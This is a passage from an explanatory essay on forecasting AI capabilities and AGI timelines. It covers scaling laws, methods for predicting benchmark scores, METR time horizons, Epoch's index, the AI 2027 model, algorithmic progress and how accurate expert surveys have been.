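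The result also depended on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which gave the models more answer choices and differed in other ways. On CoQA, a reading test, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another, but the order reversed when Lourie and colleagues switched to measuring the loss on computer code.

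The 39% figure comes from a single set of experiments and measures how well curves fit, not how far predictions missed, so it isn't a general failure rate for forecasts. Some irregular results may also reflect a narrow range of models. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models' losses were too similar, but it did show one in a study with a wider range. Still, a developer can't assume without checking that a task will scale predictably.

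### Getting a signal from weaker models

Several newer methods use a measure that is more closely tied to the task than average loss, or that changes before the task score does. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found such a measure without training any models. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 public models from 21 families and used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that vary most from model to model. One combination, roughly an average of all the scores, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%. Within each family, the main combination rose linearly with the logarithm of compute.

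Ruan and colleagues then fitted an S-curve relating these three combinations to scores on a harder task, using 47 weaker models, and tested it on 30 stronger ones. On tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words, the curve predicted the rise in scores much better than training compute did. Ruan's team published their formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held up well when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They also used results from weaker models to accurately predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, a system that takes many actions in a row to complete a task.

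But the formula needs the new model's scores on the standard benchmarks, so it is useful to someone who already has the model and wants to avoid an expensive test. To forecast the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, you would first have to predict its benchmark scores from compute, and model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability.

Another approach is to give weak models enough help that they start to succeed. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, trained small models further on examples of the task. The more examples they used, the weaker the models that began to beat guessing. They described this with the formula

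E(D) = k·(log D)^α + c

where E is the pre-training loss at which scores begin to rise and D is the number of examples. They then extended the curve down to the few examples that an ordinary prompt contains. On four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one, and often much closer. An error of 0.1 is not always small. With a scaling exponent of 0.05 and a reducible loss of 1, reducing the loss by 0.1 takes about eight times the compute. The method also predicts only where the rise begins, not how high the scores will go.

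In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) make the test easier and leave the model as it is. They show it part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third version, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each token. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, H, and more help acted much like more compute. The researchers therefore fitted a single curve to both:

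accuracy = σ(β₁·log C + β₂·H + β₃)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and the full version adds adjustable upper and lower limits. If β₁ is 2, β₂ is 8 and the logarithm is to base 10, a hint level of 0.5 has the same effect as a hundredfold increase in compute. Setting H to 0 gives the forecast for the ordinary test.

They tried this on Delphi, a series of models built to study scaling. Models trained with at most 10^20 operations scored near zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With help from the stronger model, they used these models' results to forecast the score of a model trained with 10^23 operations. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9%, while an ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. On another family, an ordinary curve fitted to two models predicted nearly 100% for the largest one,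 which scored 12%. The forecast made with the stronger model's help missed by 3 points.

The forecasts needed several random seeds for most model sizes. With the original runs alone, usually one per size, the average error on Delphi was 10.2 points instead of 3.3. The main results also leave out cases where even the largest model scored zero, on the grounds that predicting zero is trivial. A forecaster wouldn't know in advance which cases those were, and would want to know how often the method predicts an ability that fails to appear.

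A weak model's predictions on a solution it couldn't have written can also help forecast later performance. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model an expert's solution and measure, for example, how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five guesses. They compute 80 such measures and choose the one that extrapolates best within the early part of training. Across ten benchmarks, the average error was roughly half that of forecasts based on loss or compute, but the method was the most accurate on only five of them. On OpenBookQA, a science test, it missed by 6.9 points, while a forecast from compute alone was almost exactly right. All the evidence on forecasting scores comes from one model with 7 billion parameters.

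In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced the formula with a small network trained on 9,504 records of how accuracy had changed on 66 tasks in earlier training runs. Given the first fifth of a new run, the network predicts accuracy for the rest. It beat S-curves even though the researchers supplied those curves with the true future loss. It also gives 80% ranges for its predictions, which contained the true score 77.6% of the time. Most of the improvement came from using past scores without assuming a fixed curve. But a developer has to pay for a fifth of the run before getting a forecast.

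| Method | What the forecaster must have | Distance tested | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public models (Ruan and colleagues) | The new model's scores on easier tests | Weaker to stronger existing models | Much lower than for forecasts from compute |
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Training examples for the task | Up to 4 times the compute | Within 0.1 of the loss where scores rise |
| Expert solutions (Patel and colleagues) | Solutions and an early part of the run | 18 times the compute | 2.4 points, against 5.5 to 5.9 for older methods |
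| Learned predictor (Hu and colleagues) | The first fifth of the run | Up to 5 times the compute | 2.0 points, against 3.6 for S-curves |
| Hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | Worked solutions | 1,000 times the compute on Delphi | Median of 4.3 points across all families, against 21 |

The rows can't be ranked by error, because the tests differ in difficulty and in how far they extrapolate. Every method needs a task that somebody has already defined and can grade, and most also need small models whose training resembles the large model's. Only the Delphi forecast extrapolated a thousandfold, within a series of models trained with the same recipe.

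### How far small experiments can be trusted

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined the first step, from compute to loss. They found that scaling laws hold for models with as few as 4 million parameters, but only if researchers thoroughly tune settings such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was rough, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are more sensitive to these settings than large ones, which may explain why many researchers have found small experiments unreliable.

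Even with good tuning, small errors in a fitted scaling law grow as it is extrapolated further. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several separate samples of 128 runs. The curves agreed near the data but gave very different values for the irreducible loss, which makes up most of the predicted loss at much larger scales. This affected a comparison of two transformer designs that differ in where they rescale the numbers passing between layers. A fit that gave each design its own irreducible loss predicted that the design with worse experimental results would eventually do better, while a fit that gave both the same irreducible loss predicted that it would not. Both fits predicted the held-out models about equally well.

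The paper gives more reason for optimism about choosing between designs. The link that Du and colleagues found between loss and ability seems to hold across designs, as long as the training data stay the same. A developer can therefore choose the design that reaches a given loss with the least compute. But the link breaks when the data change, and developers often change their data between models. In that case, Lourie and colleagues write, small experiments "have limited ability to predict large-scale outcomes".

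### Reinforcement learning and extra computation

When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on exams in 2023, the pre-trained model and the finished one did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice questions. A forecast based on pre-training was therefore close to a forecast of the finished product, at least for exams. This is less true now that a growing share of progress comes from later training and from extra computation when people use the model.

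Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The result still depends heavily on pre-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that, on one benchmark of intermediate difficulty, models with lower pre-training loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The correlations were between −0.93 and −0.99, and pre-training loss predicted scores better after extensive reinforcement learning than before it.

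Forecasters also need to know how much further reinforcement learning will raise the score. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) proposes this formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the score after reinforcement learning with compute C, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The paper tests the curve on held-out problems of the same kind as those used in training, so a good fit doesn't show how the model will do on other kinds of problems.

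*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this curve with a simpler one, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the data almost perfectly. Their forecasts for up to twice the compute were highly reliable for mathematics and average scores, but varied more for coding and planning.

Doubling the compute is a short extrapolation, and two curves that agree over that range can diverge at larger amounts of compute. Suppose that R₀ is 30%, A is 70%, B is 1 and C_mid is 10 units. Between 5 and 20 units, a straight line on a logarithmic scale matches the S-curve to within a fraction of a percentage point. At 1,000 units, the S-curve gives 70% and the line gives 94%. Experiments often stop too early to show which curve is right. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, most runs covered only the early part of the curve, before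 any levelling off.

Forecasting is also difficult because a model's score depends on how much computation it uses after training. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and a program can check each answer. With 100 attempts, the model has about a 63% chance of solving the problem. Without the program, somebody would have to find the right answer among the wrong ones. A forecast therefore has to specify the number of attempts and the available tools as well as the model.

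Researchers can predict some of these effects when they know the technique. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to accurately predict the gains that stronger models would make on GSM8K from writing out their reasoning, and from taking the most common of five answers. They couldn't have done this for a technique that nobody had invented. Researchers also can't predict from training compute alone how much a score will depend on the software around the model, as scores did on ARC-AGI-3.

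### Abilities that nobody has tested

Forecasts sometimes carry over to new tasks. When Hu and colleagues withheld 13 of their 66 tasks from their network's training, it predicted results on those tasks slightly better than on the others. Ruan and colleagues' three combinations of scores also suggest that many abilities improve together. A new multiple-choice test of general knowledge will probably follow the pattern of the old ones.

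This is much weaker evidence about abilities unlike any that existing tests measure. Three combinations can summarise a set of benchmarks very well because the benchmarks are alike. If none of the benchmarks measures learning over months, the analysis can't show whether models differ in that ability.

Most of the evidence is also retrospective, although OpenAI's HumanEval forecast and Ruan and colleagues' published formulas are exceptions. Researchers usually check a method against a large model's existing test results, and they tend to choose tests on which some model does well. We therefore know much more about how these methods perform on abilities that did appear than about how often they predict abilities that never appear.

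Giving a model hints might extend forecasting to longer tasks. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful attempt at a task and letting the model finish from there. People could record such attempts for jobs no AI can do yet, including some of the work of running a laboratory. Someone would still have to grade the results, and measuring a very low success rate takes many attempts. The researchers estimate that one attempt at a realistic hacking test costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model.

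At present, these methods can support a forecast, to within a few points, of how the next model in a series will score on a known test. A forecast of AGI has to cover a great many tasks, some without agreed tests, and probably several changes in how developers train and use models, so successful forecasts of GSM8K scores add little confidence in it. A better test of the methods would be to register forecasts for tasks that every current model fails, including some that the next model is expected to fail too. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for various abilities before large training runs, and hoped this would become "a common goal in the field".

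## Can trends replace theory in forecasting AGI?

Many people forecast AGI from trends across the whole field instead of in one series of models. They plot some measure of AI progress over several years, extend the line and find the date when it reaches a level they associate with AGI. They don't have to know why progress has followed that line, but their forecast depends on the trend continuing and on their having chosen the right level.

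### Laws that worked before anyone explained them

People have often made good predictions from regularities they couldn't explain. In 1619, Johannes Kepler published his third law of planetary motion: the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. He found it by fitting observations, and Isaac Newton derived it from gravity only in 1687. The law also holds well beyond Kepler's data. Uranus, which astronomers had not yet discovered, is 19.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, so the law predicts a year of 19.2^1.5, or about 84 Earth years, which is correct.

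Robert Boyle reported in 1662 that halving the volume of a gas at a constant temperature doubles its pressure. Physicists did not fully explain this from the motion of molecules until the nineteenth century. Engineers also worked without theory. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of thermodynamics.

But without a theory, nobody knew where these regularities would stop. If you compress carbon dioxide at 20 °C, it follows Boyle's law fairly well at first. At about 57 times atmospheric pressure it starts to turn into liquid, and for a while further compression doesn't raise the pressure. Nothing in Boyle's experiments with air suggested that this would happen.

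Steam engines had a different kind of limit. Newcomen's engine turned about half a percent of the heat from its coal into work, and James Watt's later engines converted a few percent. Someone extending that trend would have expected efficiency to keep doubling, but Carnot's theory implies that no heat engine can exceed an efficiency of 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 373 K (100 °C) and a condenser at 303 K (30 °C), the limit is about 19%. The theory also showed engineers that using hotter steam would raise the limit.

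Trends in AI, like those in steam engines, depend on what people do. AI companies keep changing their budgets, data and methods, so past progress is a less reliable guide than the past motion of planets, which astronomers can't affect. But a trend that has lasted for years is still evidence, and anyone who expects it to break next year also needs a reason.

### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote one of the best-known early forecasts of this kind, which compared computers with brains. She tried to estimate when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

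Cotra estimated the training compute required by taking several figures from biology, which she called anchors. A human brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations per second, though estimates vary by orders of magnitude. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so learning what an adult knows takes about 10^24 operations. Another anchor counts the computation in all the nervous systems that existed over the course of human evolution, about 10^41 operations. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, for neural networks about as powerful as a brain. She then projected computer prices, spending and improvements in algorithms to find the year when each amount of compute would become affordable. Her median was around 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022.

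The data on prices and spending don't show how much training compute matches a brain's learning. Google's PaLM used more than 10^24 operations in 2022 and was clearly not AGI. If the compute available to developers grew fourfold each year, going from 10^24 to 10^41 operations would take about 28 years, so the choice of anchor could move the forecast by that much.

### METR's time horizons

The trend that forecasters now discuss most comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals to attempt the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which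 one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task, and k sets how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success, so h is its 50% time horizon. An AI with a 3-hour horizon may need much less than 3 hours to finish a task that takes a person 3 hours.

METR originally estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months, but later models improved faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, according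 to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. When METR added that model in May 2026, it warned that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably.

For the results METR published in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and some that require judgement (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models did worse on judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

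To get a date for AGI from horizons, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon is enough. Suppose that the best model has a horizon of 3 hours. Reaching a work-month of 167 hours takes log₂(167/3), or 5.8, doublings. Forecasts for this and two longer targets are:

| Target | Doublings needed | Months if each takes 4 | Months if each takes 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 5.8 | 23 | 41 |
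| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.4 | 38 | 66 |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 12.7 | 51 | 89 |

For the first two targets alone, the arrival date ranges from 23 to 66 months away. With a doubling time of four months, changing the target from a work-month to ten work-years adds about 28 months. That is about as much as changing the doubling time from four months to seven adds when the target is a work-year. More data on AI progress could settle the doubling time, but would not show which target corresponds to AGI.

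The forecast also depends on the required success rate. If k is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 3 hours has an 80% horizon of 45 minutes. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore adds two doublings, or 8 to 14 months.

### Do the horizons measure the right thing?

METR gives several reasons not to equate a long horizon with the ability to do a job. The people it times are new to the project, like freelancers on their first day, and take longer than someone who knows the work. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. AI does worse on messier tasks, and it scores substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

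*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with data on AI's performance in real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would delay a forecast by 20 months at the faster rate in the table and 35 months at the slower one. The delay would be longer if the gap is growing, as Naam argues.

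METR replies that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. If that is true of most work, unrepresentative tasks would shift the forecast dates without changing the shape of the trend. The poor results on judgement are a reason to doubt that it is, because developers can't easily score such work and so can't easily train models to do it.

Another objection is that doubling a time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the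 2-to-30-minute range could make later progress look faster or slower than it was.

The trend has done well in some other checks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts in which the person failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3, which is about 1.2 doublings, or 5 to 8 months of progress on the trend. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks.

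The starting point is even less certain for the newest models. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range is 3.6 doublings, or over a year of progress at four months per doubling.

The choice of curve matters most for forecasts far into the future. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves for models released from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. It rejected a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off, because it saw no sign of slowing and because small changes in the early data would give very different ceilings. These are sound reasons for not fitting a ceiling, but they don't show that none exists, just as early data on steam engines couldn't have revealed Carnot's limit on their efficiency.

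### Epoch's combined index

Individual benchmarks go out of date quickly, so Epoch AI combines many of them into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

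If α is 0.1 and a model's ability is 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 73%. At 20 points above, it is 88%. The method finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. It can therefore compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models and benchmarks link them. The results depend on which benchmarks are included in the index, and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists a shortage of hard benchmarks as one of its limitations.

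The index gives a long trend, but no score on it corresponds to AGI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A forecaster could accurately extend the trend to 200 points without knowing whether a system with that score could do those tasks.

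The trend has also sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Extending the earlier trend from that date would have given a forecast about 14 points too low two years later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later data, to avoid choosing a curve by eye. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. These models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

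Cotra's experience shows how much a change in a trend can affect a forecast. In January 2026, she forecast that the best model at the end of the year would have a 24-hour horizon. The long-run trend implied less than 20 hours, but she added some time because progress might have sped up. By early March, she thought 24 hours was much too low.

*METR Time Horizons* argues that the faster pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute spending. A company can increase its spending on reinforcement learning tenfold without a much larger budget if it now uses 1% of its compute for this, but not if it already uses half.

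Others think that AI is now speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this at one company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main finding was that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

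In a LessWrong comment, the blogger nostalgebraist instead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may each have had a single speed-up, when they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. The 2024 acceleration on Epoch's index came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025, by about the same factor. Adopting the technique would be a one-time change, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could produce one acceleration after another. The two explanations fit much the same past data but imply very different dates for AGI, so choosing between them requires some understanding of what causes progress.

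### The model behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research in 2027. Part of the forecast behind it extended METR's trend to a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the work of a company's best programmers much faster and more cheaply. The modellers gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. They reasoned that someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills for a two-year one. If the first doubling takes T months, the time needed for n doublings is then

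T · (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

If each doubling of AI's time horizon (the length of tasks it can complete) takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take no more than ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon would become infinite within 40 months. Starting from 3 hours, it would reach a work-year in 25 months, compared with 38 if every doubling took four months.

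Critics objected that this assumption largely determined the forecast. If today's horizon were 3 minutes instead of 3 hours, the formula would predict a work-year horizon in 32 months, only 7 months later than it does from 3 hours. With a constant doubling time, the difference would be almost 24 months. The measured horizon, which was supposed to anchor the forecast, therefore had little effect on the date. METR's data up to March 2025 also fit a constant doubling time better, though the later acceleration is closer to what the modellers expected.

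The modellers have since accepted part of this criticism. They replaced the original model in December 2025, and in mid-2026 they wrote that it was unclear what horizon an "automated coder" would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep for coding than its human software engineers. They added two other ways to estimate when such an AI will arrive. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other, which they prefer, extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

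In a simple version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. But the current uplift is in dispute. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because enthusiastic users were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April survey. The same calculation gives 33 months with a current uplift of 1.2 and 13 months with 4.

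Nobody has observed an automated coder, so the required uplift of 20 is a judgement. The full model's median is 32. The forecast also has to cover the step from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work. That step depends on how much research speeds up when coding is faster but experiments still take time and compute.

Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because he got similar dates from horizons, uplift and revenue. This agreement is weaker evidence than if three independent groups had reached it, because he chose uncertain inputs for all three. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his own dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. Brendan Halstead, another modeller, lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

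### Compute or algorithms?

Many of these forecasts assume that AI improves with "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (how much less compute a better method needs for the same result). *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder who helped discover scaling laws for language models, offers a good test of such forecasts. He wrote in December that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were ahead of every earlier model, and outside estimates had typically been too high. The very largest models may still have used more, as a participant points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

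oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models. The loss is from pre-training, measured on OpenAI's own code, and the ability score is from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A forecast based on pre-training alone would have ranked GPT-4.5 first, because it was a larger model with a clearly lower loss, but o3 beat it by 12 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. The table shows that the amount of pre-training no longer determines a model's rank. It doesn't show that compute is unimportant, because reinforcement learning also uses compute.

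Cotra's 2020 forecast assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for training every two or three years, making training four to eight times as efficient after six years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold every year, which would make training nearly 47,000 times as efficient over the same period. By that estimate, forecasts driven mainly by hardware left out most of the progress.

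However, researchers cannot measure algorithmic progress as directly as they can count chips. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public data and methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times a year. They used at most 10^19 operations per model and studied only pre-training.

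Scale may explain part of the difference. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that some improvements help large models much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress would then come from using more compute, and would disappear if compute stopped growing.

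This affects how to interpret Kaplan's finding. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, algorithms account for 56% of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. If Patel and Han's figure of 1.9 is used for efficiency instead, they account for 31%. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress.

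Kaplan's finding weakens the argument that AI progress must slow when companies run short of chips or electricity. The argument still has some force, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The finding also leaves forecasters with a less predictable trend to extend, because companies can't schedule discoveries years ahead as they do chip orders and data centre construction.

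OpenAI's loss figures show how abruptly the pace of improvement can change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pre-training loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the models' abilities grew enormously. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

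In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user replies that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the steep line shows a company catching up and should flatten when the backlog runs out. If AI-assisted research caused the drop, the line could stay steep or get steeper. Ten months of data are too little to distinguish these explanations, but a forecaster who extends the steep line through 2028 has to assume the cause will last.

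## How accurate have forecasts of AI been?

People have used trends and judgement to predict human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and the experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. If people in 1965, 1985 and 2005 all expect human-level AI in about 20 years, we learn very little from them about when it will arrive.

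### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace has led four large surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023, the researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. That date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Grace answers questions about her methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

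The survey also asked when AI could automate every occupation. The combined answers reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. 80,000 Hours finds this hard to explain, since occupations are bundles of tasks. Respondents may have imagined that people would keep a few jobs, such as priest, whatever machines could do, or they may not have thought carefully about the questions. In either case, a change of wording moved the date by more than twice the 26 years between the quartiles (2039 and 2065) of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

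Analysts' choices also affect the published dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so the analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Suppose half the respondents are sure AGI will arrive in 2035 and the other half are sure it will arrive in 2095. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance by any year in between, while averaging their dates gives 2065, a year nobody chose.

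Some of the researchers' shorter-term forecasts have already proved wrong. In 2022, they expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027. In 2023, they moved the date to 2025, although AI could arguably do it already and certainly could by 2024. They also gave only a 5% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033.

Researchers' largest known forecasting error is in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-produced, computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than forecast.

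A median date of 2054 is compatible with some chance of success by 2026, so forecasts that give probabilities are more useful here. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a similar question, though it also counted AI that "substantially" assisted in a solution. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 20% by 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median of 60% by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* shows that the experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving at least 81% and another quarter 30% or less. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so success by 2026 doesn't by itself refute the panel.

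### Scoring the forecasts made since 2025

Benjamin Todd checked a wider set of forecasts in October, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and joined the institute's panel that August. He concludes that superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

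| Measure | Panel's median for the end of 2026 | Todd's forecast for the same date | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Mostly lower than Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | 14% (experts) | 23% | At least 33% |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours (experts) | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
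| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion for leading AI companies | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The institute's reports support Todd's main point but differ from him on some details. He writes that AI had reached 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives 33%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. According to a comment on that report, the test had 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 53% would mean solving eight, so the two figures differ by only three problems. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them, so the commenter thought the jump exaggerated the overall improvement. Even so, 33% was more than twice the experts' median forecast for 2026 and equal to their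 median for 2030.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast for AI's time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. AI had therefore passed the public's forecast and almost reached the experts' with more than seven months of the year left. Todd says that most people expected 3 hours and that AI got there in April, but only the public's median was 3 hours.

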